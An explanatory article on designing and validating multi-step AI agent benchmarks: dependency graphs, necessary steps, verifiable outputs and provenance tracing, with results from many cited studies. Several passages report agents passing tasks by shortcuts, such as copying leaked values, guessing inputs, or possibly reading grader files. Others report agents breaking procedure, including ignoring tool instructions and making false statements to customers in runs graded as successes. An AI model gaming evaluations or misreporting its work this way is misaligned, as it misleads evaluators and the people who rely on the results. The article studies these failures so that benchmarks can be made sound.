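# How benchmark designers check multi-step agent tasks: data flow between steps, necessary steps and verifiable outputs

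## What makes an agent task depend on all its steps

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks with a fixed procedure for scoring attempts at them. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next move until it stops. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query, a shell command or a web service. In programming tasks the agent also works on a repository, the folder that holds a software project's code and change history.

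Many newer benchmarks use tasks that span several tools or repositories. A high score on such a task suggests that the agent can carry out steps that depend on one another. That inference fails if the agent could have skipped a step, if a later step never used an earlier step's output, or if nobody can tell a right result from a wrong one.

### How a run becomes a score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions and the results it received during a trial. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end, which can differ from what the agent reports. A flight-booking agent may write that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an output is correct. Inspect, the evaluation software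 of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has similar parts under other names: a dataset of samples, a solver that produces an answer for each, and a scorer that grades the answers.

SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, shows the simplest version. The agent receives a bug report from a real open-source project and the repository as it stood before the fix. It writes a patch (a set of code changes), which the benchmark's software applies before running the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass with the developers' own fix, called the gold patch. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after that fix, so they catch damage to existing behaviour. The patch counts as correct if all these test files pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that this procedure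 may accept wrong patches, because the test files need not cover everything a patch can affect.

Customer-service tasks need more machinery, because the agent changes records and talks to someone while doing it. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, built 555 such tasks. Every trial starts from a fresh copy of a mock company's records. A second language model plays the customer and sees only the agent's replies. The trial ends when the simulated customer considers the matter closed, or after 30 turns or 1,200 seconds. The graders then compare the trajectory and the final records with a list of checks written for that task: calls the agent had to make, the values in them, their order, the content of the reply, the records that should have changed and the ones that should not. Each check $c$ gives 1 or 0, and the result for task $i$ is their product:

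$$Y_i = \prod_{c \in D_i} c(\tau_i, x_T)$$

Here $D_i$ is the list of checks, $\tau_i$ the trajectory and $x_T$ the final state. A single zero fails the whole task. The benchmark's score is the number of passed tasks divided by 555, so Claude Sonnet 5, with 451 passes, scored 81.26%.

Agents behave differently from run to run, so one run per task is not enough to measure how reliably they complete it. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.53% over three rounds of the same benchmark but passed only 434 tasks, or 78.20%, in all three. Designers can also replace the all-or-nothing rule with partial credit, which Anthropic recommends for tasks with several components. Anthropic reasons that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails at the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

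### Three properties of a refund task

Suppose a benchmark task is to resolve support ticket T-81. The agent reads the ticket and finds a complaint about an overcharge on order 4417. It looks up that order in a billing tool, which returns an overcharge of 36.20. It then records a refund of 36.20 for order 4417 in a ledger.

A designer can draw the task as a dependency graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that B uses something A produced. One arrow carries the order number from the ticket to the billing lookup, and another carries the amount from the billing lookup to the ledger entry. The ledger entry also uses the order number, so a third arrow goes directly from the ticket to the ledger entry.

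Data flow is traceable when someone reading the trajectory can find where each value in a tool call came from, which is the value's argument source. *ToolLIFT* (2026), a method for training models to plan tool calls, separates direct values, which the request or its fixed context supplies, from references to an earlier tool's output. In the refund task, T-81 is a direct value, 4417 is a reference to the ticket, and 36.20 is a reference to the billing record. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training conversations, also records how many turns after a value enters the conversation a tool call uses it. If the value enters at turn 1 and a tool call uses it at turn 3, the chain has length 2.

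Two values can be equal without coming from the same source. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has to refund a charge C2 but has looked only at another charge, C1. Reading 49.99 from C1 does not establish the amount of C2, even if C2 is also 49.99. By the same reasoning, an agent that opened the billing record of order 4471 by mistake and found an overcharge of 36.20 there would write a correct ledger entry without evidence for it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tracing is limited because the trajectory shows what information the agent had and what it did, but not what the model relied on internally.

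A step is necessary if an agent has no available way to reach the required result without it. In a simple example from *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a payment task becomes impossible when the payment tool is removed, whatever other tools remain. A step is decorative if the task description includes it but an agent can skip it and get the same result. A bypass is a way to get a passing score while avoiding work the designer wanted the task to require.

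The word "available" carries most of the weight in that definition. If $R$ is the set of all routes that reach the required result, and each route $r$ is the set of steps in it, the necessary steps are the ones common to every route:

$$N = \bigcap_{r \in R} r$$

Nobody can list all of $R$ for a realistic task, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the overlap from the successful runs of several models. This estimate can include a tool that some untried route would avoid. If the refund agent gets a second tool that returns invoices, the billing lookup may no longer be necessary, even though the billing tool is unchanged. A model can also avoid a tool by using what it remembers from training. In the same experiments, several models still produced correct answers after the supposedly critical tools were removed, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of overfitting to the datasets.

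Verifiable outputs are results that a grader can show to be right or wrong. The run must leave a result behind, and the grader must have something to compare it with. The ledger entry qualifies because the designer knows what the billing database holds for order 4417, but a closing message telling the customer that the refund is on its way does not. Banerjee and colleagues examined four systems and found that grading the reply alone gave success rates 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher than applying the full list of checks. Intermediate artifacts, the files and records that one step produces for a later step to use, can also be verifiable, and checking them can show where a failed run first went wrong.

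### How the properties come apart

In a variant of the invented task, the customer writes in the ticket, "You charged me 36.20 too much." The agent reads this, looks up order 4417 anyway, gets 36.20 from the billing tool and records the refund. The trajectory contains the lookup, the amount in the ledger matches the billing tool's output, and the dependency graph looks the same as before. But the lookup is no longer necessary, because an agent that copied the number from the ticket would produce the same ledger entry and get the same score.

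The task as written does not reward the lookup, though a sensible company would still want it because customers get amounts wrong. A designer could make the lookup matter by having the customer misremember the figure as 40, or by leaving the figure out. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *E-Bench*. When they turn a planned database change into a request, they replace values that come from the database with the rule that yields them, so the request asks the agent to add "the unavailable songs in my favorites" without listing them. Their principle is that a task belongs in the benchmark only if solving it requires interacting with the environment. By their own labelling, later steps depend on earlier results in 207 of their 323 tasks.

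Some real tickets in SWE-bench give away the answer. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) reports a manual review of SWE-bench Verified, a curated subset of 500 tasks, that found the solution in the description or discussion of 37 bug reports. The effect on a score can be much bigger than that share suggests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 screening of one system's apparent successes on SWE-bench. Of these, 32.67% involved a leaked solution and another 31.08% had passed weak tests. Without those cases, the system's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. Whether a leak spoils a task depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. Keeping the leaked text may be fair if programmers on the job receive equally explicit bug reports, but not if the benchmark claims to measure working out a fix from an ordinary report.

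A step can also be necessary without passing data to another step. *AgentSkiller* (2026), a system for generating agent tasks, distinguishes information flow, where one tool's output is a mandatory input to another, from state dependencies, where an operation works only after the system has reached a certain state. Logging in is the standard example of a state dependency. If the refund ledger accepts entries only from an agent with an open session, the agent must log in, but the login produces neither 4417 nor 36.20, so a designer who traced only values would miss it.

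A necessary step can also leave no trace in the environment's final state. With the original ticket, which doesn't give the amount, the agent needs the billing lookup, but the lookup is a read. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages, and in its model only writes change the environment. The lookup therefore leaves the billing database unchanged, and a comparison of the databases before and after the run shows only the new ledger entry. The designer can infer from the figure 36.20 that the agent probably consulted something, but not that it consulted the record of order 4417. To check the lookup itself, the designer has to keep the trajectory and grade that too.

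A step can be required by the rules without being necessary to reach the correct outcome. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports 11 instances, in runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, in which the agent was told to use a calculator tool but did the sum in its own text. The calculator wasn't necessary, because a model can add 248 and 259 without it. A grader that checks only the outcome will miss such violations for the same reason it misses reads. Using a language model as judge, Cao and colleagues found that between 27% and 78% of the successes reported on the earlier τ-bench involved some breach of procedure, such as a skipped rule or a false statement to the customer.

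### Task validity and outcome validity

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist puts these problems into a more general frame. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, derived it from their own experience, a survey of 17 benchmarks and known faults, and it rests on two conditions. Task validity means that a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the evaluation result truly indicates success. Together they form a chain of two equivalences:

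$$\text{ability} \iff \text{task success} \iff \text{positive result}$$

Either link can fail without the other. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found seven with flaws in the first link and seven with flaws in the second.

Step necessity is the part of task validity that requires an agent to succeed only if it has the target ability. If that ability is fetching an amount from one system and entering it in another, the ticket that states 36.20 lets an agent without the ability succeed. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a benchmark score supports a claim about a capability only when the evaluation keeps that capability necessary for success. For tasks that span several repositories, the matching requirement is joint necessity, under which a task passes only when every participating repository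 has changed.

The "if" half can fail even when every step is necessary. For example, if a fault in the billing tool makes it return an error for order 4417, the task is impossible. The checklist therefore recommends an automatic solver that completes the task, as evidence that the set-up works. It also recommends isolating the agent from the correct answers, since an agent that can open the grader's files can pass without doing any of the steps.

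Verifiable outputs fall under outcome validity. For tasks that change records, the checklist calls for a reference that includes every state a successful agent could reach, a grader that checks irrelevant records as well as relevant ones, and a test that trivial changes are unlikely to pass. For the refund, the grader should accept a ledger entry whatever the agent writes in the memo field, and should detect whether the agent also refunded order 4418. An amount such as 36.20 is a better test than a yes-or-no flag, which an agent could guess correctly.

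Traceable data flow can matter for task validity or outcome validity, depending on how the benchmark defines success. If success means only that the ledger is correct, a trace is evidence about task validity, because it shows whether the agents that passed did the work the designer intended. When the agent must also have grounds for the payment, the trace is part of the result to be graded, and the benchmark lacks outcome validity if its grader ignores it. Lin and colleagues take the second view and fail a refund that the agent issued before establishing the amount, even if the amount was right.

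Anthropic, by contrast, advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. Its guide says that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. On the checklist's website, Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring the process alongside the outcome. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because a grader can require evidence without prescribing a path. Lin and colleagues let the agent gather information by any route and act in any order that the dependencies allow. For the refund, the agent could open the billing record before or after another lookup, as long as it read the overcharge on order 4417 before writing 36.20 in the ledger.

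## Building tasks in which later steps need earlier results

A designer can make the billing lookup in the refund task necessary by leaving the amount out of the ticket. Doing this for hundreds of tasks requires many facts that the agent cannot know in advance, and requests that it cannot fulfil without finding them.

### Hidden data in E-Bench

Zheng and colleagues produced both for E-Bench by inventing data for three Tencent products: the game *Honor of Kings*, the music service QQ Music and the conferencing service Tencent Meeting. Each simulated product runs on a database whose tables refer to one another. For example, a song's row contains its album's identifier, and the album's row contains an artist's identifier. Such a reference, called a foreign key, is valid only if the row it points to exists.

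The researchers drew a dependency graph of the tables and filled each table after the ones it depends on, so artists came before albums and albums before songs. A language model wrote the rows but could add them only through an insertion tool, and the database rejected any row with a broken reference. Scripts then repaired errors that foreign keys cannot catch, such as a stored total that did not match the rows it counted. The finished databases hold 76,317 rows in 41 tables. Every reference points to an existing record, so a task can require several lookups in a row without the agent reaching a missing one.

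The task generator, Claude Opus 4.7, works on a temporary copy of a database. It can query every table directly and write programs that call the product's tools. It inspects the data, chooses which records to change, changes them, and then writes a request that a user might have made. The software saves the changes to the database as the correct result. The request names what a user would know, such as a playlist, and gives only a rule for finding the rest.

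In one Tencent Meeting request, an employee asks for an urgent meeting with the two longest-serving colleagues in his group and the longest-serving member of a design group, all based in Shenzhen. He wants the earliest hour that week when all four are free, and the smallest ordinary room that fits them. The employee doesn't name the colleagues, the time or the room, so the agent has to identify the people before it can read their schedules, and it needs the schedules before it can book anything.

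Zheng and colleagues call the agent under test the solver. It receives the request and 25 to 33 product tools, depending on the product, but cannot query the database directly. They describe two gaps between the generator and the solver. The information gap consists of facts that the generator could see but the request leaves out. The tool gap is a difference in computing power: the generator could filter thousands of rows with one query, while the solver has to page through search results. Only the information gap makes an earlier result necessary, since the tool gap just makes the result more laborious to get.

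Before a task enters the benchmark, three strong models attempt it with the generator's own tools, and at least two must reproduce the recorded change. The researchers also drop tasks that a weak model solves easily. Agreement among the strong models is good evidence that the request leads to the recorded result, but because these models can read the database directly, it doesn't show that the product tools expose everything the solver needs. However, at least 92.61% of the tasks can be solved with the product tools alone, since Opus-4.8 solved that share at least once in three attempts during testing, using code that could call only those tools.

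The researchers ran 11 models on each of the 323 tasks three times, with and without code execution. They graded each run by comparing the final database with the recorded change. The table covers four of the models.

| Model | Average success, tools only | Average success, with code | Success in all three runs, tools only | Success in all three runs, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.79% | 77.61% | 58.82% | 65.80% |
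| GPT-5.5 | 72.03% | 77.19% | 57.59% | 66.90% |
| Opus-4.8 | 68.78% | 81.11% | 50.81% | 68.66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.47% | 47.68% | 17.34% | 25.35% |

### What counts as a step when the agent can write code

Code execution narrows the tool gap but not the information gap. The agent writes a Python script that calls the product tools as functions, so it can loop over search results and compute totals, but it still has to discover the hidden facts through those tools. Every model improved with code execution. The average number of tool calls per task fell from 60.42 to 15.86, and the average number of turns (rounds in which the model acts and reads the results) fell from 14.87 to 9.87.

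An agent's call count can understate its work, because a script that looks up forty songs in a loop counts as one call in the agent's log and forty in the product's. A designer who defines a step as one tool call therefore gets a different number of steps for the same task when the interface changes. The relation between call count and success also changed with the interface. Across 33 combinations of model and product, more calls went with higher success when the agents had only the product tools (a correlation of +0.57), and with somewhat lower success when they could write code (−0.36).

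*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) warns that a high call count may reflect an inefficient interface rather than a difficult task. The researchers gave agents identical office tasks through different interfaces. On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software firm, the median task took 14.0 calls with individual tools and 12.8 with a command shell alone, but the median shell call contained four commands, which counted as one call.

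In E-Bench, code raised average success by 8.68 percentage points on the 207 tasks with cross-step dependency and by 10.61 points on tasks that select records by several conditions. If dependent steps were hard mainly because values must be carried from one call to the next, code should have helped most on the tasks that have them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that code takes over more of the computation than of the decisions about what to look up next. The evidence is thin, since the gap is about two points and the average task has almost three of these labels, so the groups overlap.

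A script can also remove a dependency. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on sequences in which one function's result is an argument of the next. With separate calls, the model received the first result before making the second call. In the script version, each function returned only its arguments, so the model had to work out the intermediate value from its own knowledge and write it into the script. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.2% this way, against 80.8% with separate calls. The higher score shows that the model can predict the right calls, but no data passed between them. E-Bench's invented records prevent this, because a model can't use general knowledge to work out which songs a fictional user has marked as favourites.

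### Chains, forks and merges

The simplest dependency graph is a chain, in which each step uses only the result of the step before. A fork occurs when several later steps use the same result, and a merge occurs when one step needs several earlier results. Even the refund task has both, because several later steps use the order number, and the ledger entry needs both the order number and the amount.

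*The Amazing Agent Race* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined the dependency graphs of six benchmarks and found that 55 to 100% of the tasks in each were simple chains, with averages of roughly 2 to 5 steps. ToolBench and ToolHop contained only chains. The share was 94% in TaskBench, 62% in T-Eval and 55% in NESTFUL. The 100% figure for GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, deserves less weight because GAIA has no structured reference solutions. The researchers used the step counts reported by its annotators and treated every task as a chain.

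Each of the 1,400 puzzles in their own benchmark starts from a Wikipedia article and ends in a single digit. The clues describe pages and operations without naming the page titles or the tools. In 800 puzzles the tool sequences follow one another, while the other 600 contain branches that split and rejoin, which the researchers call diamonds. In a typical diamond, the agent finds a place on a Wikipedia page, looks up its elevation in one branch and the number of nearby points of interest in the other, and then combines the two numbers, so a mistake about the place affects both branches.

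Software generates the puzzles in eight stages:

1. It collects pages by following links from a random popular article.
2. A language model plans a route through them.
3. The software turns the plan into concrete lookups, tool sequences and calculations.
4. It tries every tool sequence on the live services and drops the ones that fail.
5. It connects the stops by links or searches.
6. It inserts the diamonds.
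7. It runs the whole puzzle in dependency order to compute the answer.
8. A language model writes the clues.

A puzzle survives only if the clues match the route closely enough, imply the same digit and contain no page titles.

The best result on the sequential puzzles was 37.2%, from Claude Code running Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. Kim and colleagues also measured the share of required pages an agent opened and the share of tool sequences it carried out. With GPT-5.4-mini, 30.9% of runs on the sequential puzzles failed after the agent missed more than half of the required pages, compared with 47.3% on the puzzles with diamonds. Failures in tool use fell from 8.6% to 3.8%. The researchers conclude that the agents use tools well but navigate badly.

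Their method of counting favours that conclusion somewhat, because a run that went wrong in both ways counts as a navigation failure. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of forks and merges. Puzzles with diamonds average 22.1 stops, compared with 15.0 for sequential ones, so they give an agent more opportunities to get lost.

A more serious problem is that many agents got the right digit without following the route. On the puzzles with diamonds, between 45% and 58% of correct answers came from runs that opened fewer than 30% of the required pages, rising to 88% at the highest difficulty level. Kim and colleagues found that the clues often revealed enough for an agent to guess a tool's input. An agent that recognises a city from its description can look up the elevation without opening the page meant to supply the city's name. The dependency graph has an arrow from that page to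 the elevation lookup, but the agent can get the name elsewhere, just as the refund agent could copy 36.20 from the customer's message.

A blind guess also succeeds one time in ten, so some of these answers must be luck. Kim and colleagues argue that most are not, because the agents in these runs got 60.9% of the intermediate values right. They treat the shortcuts as a limitation rather than a fundamental threat to validity, since the page count exposes them. But someone who reads only the accuracy score would not see them. Without the shortcuts, accuracy on the puzzles with diamonds falls from 31% to between 14% and 17%. The difficulty levels also become unreliable, since Claude Code scored 27.5% on the easiest of these puzzles and 42.0% on the hardest.

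### Questions that resist a single search

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts while writing the questions for *InfoMosaic-Bench*. The benchmark has 77 tools and 621 questions about medicine, finance, maps, video, the web and combinations of these. One finance question asks for a technology company headquartered in Austin that made a profit in the first quarter of 2025 and a loss in the second, had second-quarter revenue between 70 and 80 million dollars, and met certain conditions on its share price.

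A planning model sends research assignments to a second model, which has the specialised tools, and combines the results into a question with several conditions. Another model then splits the question into its separate conditions, and a model with only web search tries to find the answer from each. If a condition reveals too much, the planning model makes it vaguer or joins it to another. The process repeats until no single condition identifies the answer and web search fails to answer the whole question.

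Three automatic filters also apply. One discards questions that took too few tool calls to construct, another discards answers that do not follow exactly from the collected tool outputs, and the last removes contradictory or unnatural wording. Human reviewers then correct or reject any remaining problem cases.

Accuracy was 45.1% on questions produced without the search-and-rewrite rounds and 31.3% on questions that went through them. Du and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the rounds remove shortcuts. It probably is, but vaguer conditions in the rewritten questions would also lower the score of an agent that used all the right tools.

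The finished questions were less resistant to web search than the procedure suggests. GPT-5 answered 38.2% of them with web search alone, even though the search-and-rewrite rounds had also used GPT-5. A failed search during construction shows only that one attempt missed the answer, and another attempt may find it. The specialised tools made little difference overall, with GPT-5 scoring 38.6% when it used them. They raised accuracy on video questions from 36% to 46% but lowered it on medical questions from 53.1% to 43.4%. In those single-subject tests the specialised tools replaced web search, so the drop in medicine may partly reflect its loss.

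These questions also differ in structure from the meeting request in E-Bench. An agent with a list of candidate companies can check their headquarters, profits and revenue in any order, or all at once. The answer must meet every condition, but no check depends on the result of another. A question can therefore require many tool calls, few of which have to happen in a particular order.

### Dependency depth

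Dependency depth measures that sequence. It is the number of steps on the longest path through the dependency graph. A step that needs no earlier result has depth 1, and any other step $v$ is one deeper than the deepest step it relies on:

$$d(v) = 1 + \max_{u \to v} d(u)$$

A task's depth is the largest $d(v)$ in it. The refund takes three calls and has depth 3. Looking up forty known songs and adding up their lengths takes forty-one steps but has depth 2. A diamond has four steps and depth 3, because its two branches can run in parallel.

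When agents make separate calls, the depth of a run (its longest chain of dependent calls) cannot exceed its number of turns, because calls issued in the same turn cannot use one another's results. In E-Bench without code, runs averaged 60.42 calls in 14.87 turns, so the average depth was at most about 15 calls. This limit does not apply when agents write scripts, because a single script can run a long chain of dependent calls within one turn.

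In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated depth for 7,699 mathematics problems. They turned the steps of the official solutions into small Python tools, then had a language model list each solution's steps in order and sort them into hop groups. The first step starts a group. For each later step, the model judges whether it could run in parallel with an existing group, meaning that it needs nothing the group produces. If so, the step joins that group; otherwise it starts a new one. The hop count is the number of groups, so five independent calculations count as one hop, while five that must run in sequence count as five.

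The rule relies on the model to recognise indirect dependence. Suppose step C uses the result of B, and B uses the result of A. Because C takes nothing directly from A, a model that applied the rule literally could put C in A's group and count two hops instead of three.

Difficulty does rise with hop count. GPT-4o-mini solved 88% of two-hop problems and 60% of six-hop problems when given exactly the intended tools, and 88% and 45% without any tools. The decline without tools can't come from passing results between them, which means that much of the added difficulty is in the mathematics itself.

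A hop count also describes the official solution, and an agent may solve the problem differently. GPT-5 reached 99.2% accuracy with the intended tools available but called a tool on only 3.9% of the problems, so it completed zero hops on the rest. Choi and colleagues caution that its near-perfect accuracy on problems with longer intended tool sequences therefore does not show that it could carry out those sequences if it had to. They also assembled a harder set of 329 problems with human-written tools, on which having the intended tools made a bigger difference. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, solved 18% of the seven-hop problems in this set without tools and 77% with tools and an explicit plan.

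A measure of task depth is only as accurate as the dependency links it is based on. *ParaAgent* (2026), a project for training agents to act in parallel, includes a graph of 50,011 tools. Language models judged which tools depend on which and accepted 147,503 links. The later tool requires a value or state from the earlier one in only 43,087 of these, while the rest show an order that may vary with the task. Treating all of them as dependencies would overstate how deep the tasks are.

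*AgentOmnia* (2026) describes 45,855 training tasks drawn from a similar graph, with links proposed from tool descriptions and input formats. Such links are plausible, but a particular task may not use them. *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further by checking each task's own graph. It joins small, separately tested tasks into longer ones, and a program confirms that every input comes from either the starting data or the outcome of an earlier part. This check catches inputs that have no source, but not values that the agent could also find elsewhere, which is how the shortcuts in *The Amazing Agent Race* arose.

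### Invented environments and live services

Such tasks are easier to build in an environment the designer controls. If the refund agent worked on a company's real ledger, the second trial would begin with the first trial's refund already in place. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a project for training agents that operate websites, uses six synthetic sites for this reason. On these sites, agents can log in, change records and take irreversible actions, and the software resets the database between runs. As in E-Bench, the model that proposes the tasks can query the database directly.

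Using live services avoids the question of whether an imitation is accurate. *C-World* (2026), a system for creating agent environments, offers live calls for evaluations that must be faithful to the real service. But *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) notes that easily accessible services often allow only simple reads, while complex services are expensive to set up and unstable. That restricts the dependencies a designer can build, because an agent that can only read never has to establish a fact before acting on it. Having a language model imitate the service is cheap, but the model may return false results or fail to track earlier changes. A later step could then fail because the simulator didn't preserve the effect of an earlier one.

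The Amazing Agent Race stores reference results when each puzzle is generated, but agents query live services during the test. Reducing the final value to one digit does not absorb small changes in what the services return, although Kim and colleagues argue that it does. If a map service revises a final value from 161 metres to 162, the last digit changes from 1 to 2 and a correct agent fails. The use of stable data, such as elevations and country statistics, in 15 of the 17 kinds of tool sequence is better protection.

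Invented environments also have faults, some of which directly affect the dependencies between steps. Before comparing interfaces on TheAgentCompany, Mak and colleagues had to repair its simulated coworkers, which missed messages, ended conversations early or relied on outdated information. An agent that needs a figure from such a coworker may never receive it. *CompoWorld* (2026), which describes a system in which coding agents build the environments, reports that manual spot checks found generally consistent behaviour but acknowledges that such checks cannot cover the full complexity of real services.

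*ClawsBench* (2026) uses imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack. Its designers checked them against recorded requests and responses from real accounts, fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug and documented 65 peculiarities of the real services. Such details can determine whether a step is needed. For example, if the real calendar returns only a participant's identifier but the imitation also returns the email address, an agent using the imitation can skip a lookup that the real calendar would require.

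The invented environment is better for testing whether agents can use earlier results, because the designer decides where each fact appears and can restore the environment after every run. Success there does not establish that the same agents would succeed on the real QQ Music, and Zheng and colleagues plan to extend their benchmark towards live products. They have withheld E-Bench's tasks and databases so that nobody can train a model on them. This protects the hidden facts, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether any of the 323 requests give those facts away.

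## Tracing where each value came from

A designer can find such leaks by listing where each argument value in every tool call came from. The designer can declare these sources while writing the task or work them out afterwards from an agent's trajectory. Declared sources describe the route the designer intended, which the agent may not have taken.

### Declaring sources in advance

*ToolLIFT* has a model write its whole plan before any tool runs. The outputs don't exist yet, so when an argument depends on one, the model writes a placeholder naming the tool that will supply it. A plan for the refund would have placeholders for the ticket tool and the billing tool in place of 4417 and 36.20.

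The reference solution has the same form, so a program can compare the two plans argument by argument. The source error rate is the share of arguments with the wrong source:

$$\text{SER} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\left[\widehat{\text{src}}(a) \neq \text{src}(a)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the set of required arguments, $\text{src}(a)$ is the correct source of argument $a$, and $\widehat{\text{src}}(a)$ is the source in the model's plan. On a set of everyday tasks, a small Llama model gave 5.54% of arguments the wrong source after training that specifically rewarded correct sources, compared with 10.15% after training with a simpler reward for exact matches. Both figures cover only plans that chose the right tools, so they may understate how often models confuse sources.

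In one ToolLIFT example, a user asks an agent to record a project update as audio, transcribe the recording, convert the transcript into a PDF and email the PDF. A model trained with an earlier method chose a printing tool for the PDF conversion, then attached the unconverted transcript from the second step to the email. A grader that compared only tool names would detect the printing tool but not the wrong attachment.

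ToolLIFT's placeholders name a tool, but not a particular call or a field in its output. If the refund agent looked up both order 4417 and order 4471, the placeholder for the amount would be the same whichever record supplied it. *SAP* uses more precise references, which give the turn, the call and the field. It assigns each argument one of five source types:

- Initial state: the value was in the environment before the conversation began. It reaches the agent through the user's message or a lookup in the same turn.
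- Earlier output: a tool returned the value in a previous turn.
- Earlier user message: the user supplied the value in a previous turn.
- New value: the user introduces the value in the current turn.
- Fallback: the planned source turned out to be unusable, so the generator took a value from elsewhere. The record keeps the planned source as well.

SAP generates training conversations in three stages. One model outlines the conversation and declares a source for each argument. A second model fills in the values while software executes each call. A third model writes the user's messages. Because the messages come last, SAP can control what they reveal. When a value comes from an earlier turn, the new message must not repeat it and may refer to it only vaguely, as in "that file".

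The declarations greatly change the resulting data. SAP's developers generated 500 conversations with each of several versions of the system. With the full system, 89% of conversations ran successfully and 29.5% of arguments came from earlier outputs. Without declared sources, 92% ran successfully, but no arguments came from earlier outputs. A designer who checked only whether the calls worked would have preferred the version without any data flow between turns. The argument shares rely on labels that the planning model attached to its own values, although software checked that the references were legal.

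A good outline does not guarantee that steps will depend on earlier ones. When four models filled in the same 500 outlines, the share of arguments taken from earlier outputs ranged from 9.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 34.4% with Qwen3.5-Plus. The fallback rate helps find planned dependencies that do not exist. It rose from 2.06% to 15.75% when the developers kept the declarations but dropped the outline, largely because the plan relied on outputs that no preceding tool had produced. In a benchmark, each fallback would mark an arrow in the dependency graph that the designer needs to repair or delete.

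### Measuring how far values travel

SAP also turns the sources into an argument dependency graph. Its nodes are individual arguments instead of whole steps, and its arrows show where a later argument reuses an earlier value. The chain length of an argument $v$ is

$$L(v) = \text{turn}(v) - \text{origin}(v)$$

where $\text{turn}(v)$ is the turn in which a tool call uses the value and $\text{origin}(v)$ is the turn in which the value first entered the conversation. A turn here begins with a user message and includes all the tool calls that follow it, unlike the turns in E-Bench, which are rounds of model activity.

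Suppose a support manager spreads the refund over three messages. The first asks the agent to open ticket T-81, the second to look up the order in the billing tool, and the third to record the refund. The agent then fills in four arguments:

| Argument | Value | Source | Turn of use | Turn of origin | $L(v)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket number, ticket lookup | T-81 | Manager's message | 1 | 1 | 0 |
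| Order number, billing lookup | 4417 | Ticket | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Order number, ledger entry | 4417 | Ticket | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Amount, ledger entry | 36.20 | Billing record | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The mean chain length is

$$\bar{L} = \frac{0 + 1 + 2 + 1}{4} = 1$$

and the longest chain is 2. SAP calls an argument dependent if its chain length is at least 1, so three of the four arguments, or 75%, are dependent. If the manager also dictated a memo for the ledger entry in the third message, the mean would fall to 0.8 and the dependent share to 60%, although every original dependency would remain. It therefore helps to report the longest chain alongside the averages.

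Chain length can also rise when a task gets worse. If the ticket states the overcharge, 36.20 first appears in turn 1, so the amount's chain length becomes 2 and the mean rises to 1.25, even though the agent no longer needs the billing lookup. This happens because chain length measures the distance between a value's first appearance and its use, not whether the agent needed the steps in between.

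A single request has the opposite problem. If the manager asks for the whole refund in one message, all three calls belong to the same turn, so every chain length is 0. E-Bench's meeting request would also score 0, despite its hidden facts. For such tasks, a designer can count tool calls instead of turns. The refund's figures then match those in the table, because each of the three turns there contained one call.

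SAP's developers applied their measures to about 11,000 conversations from ToolACE and 5,000 from APIGen-MT, two public training sets, and to 9,000 of their own. They found the public sets consistently shallow, with short chains and few dependent arguments. The measures require only a conversation and a source for each argument, so designers can also compute them for benchmark tasks.

Some evidence suggests that the missing dependencies affect performance. A small model trained on SAP's data scored 30.4% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls. The same model scored 24.0% when trained instead on an equal amount of data generated without declared sources. The largest drop, 10.5 percentage points, was on tasks with long contexts, where it is easier to lose track of a value. Both training sets were generated with the leaderboard's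 own tools and simulator, so declaring sources may help less on unfamiliar tools.

### Rebuilding the links from logs

Most trajectories don't record where each argument's value came from. They list calls in order, but adjacent calls may be unrelated, and a call may use a value that a tool returned many calls earlier. The simplest way to reconstruct the links is to search earlier outputs for each argument's value.

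Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, use a strict version of this search. Their program links an output to a later argument only when a distinctive value matches uniquely. The value must be a web address, an absolute file path, a file name, a UUID (a long identifier designed to be unique) or a hash (a code computed from data). They describe the link as a record of reused text rather than evidence of causation.

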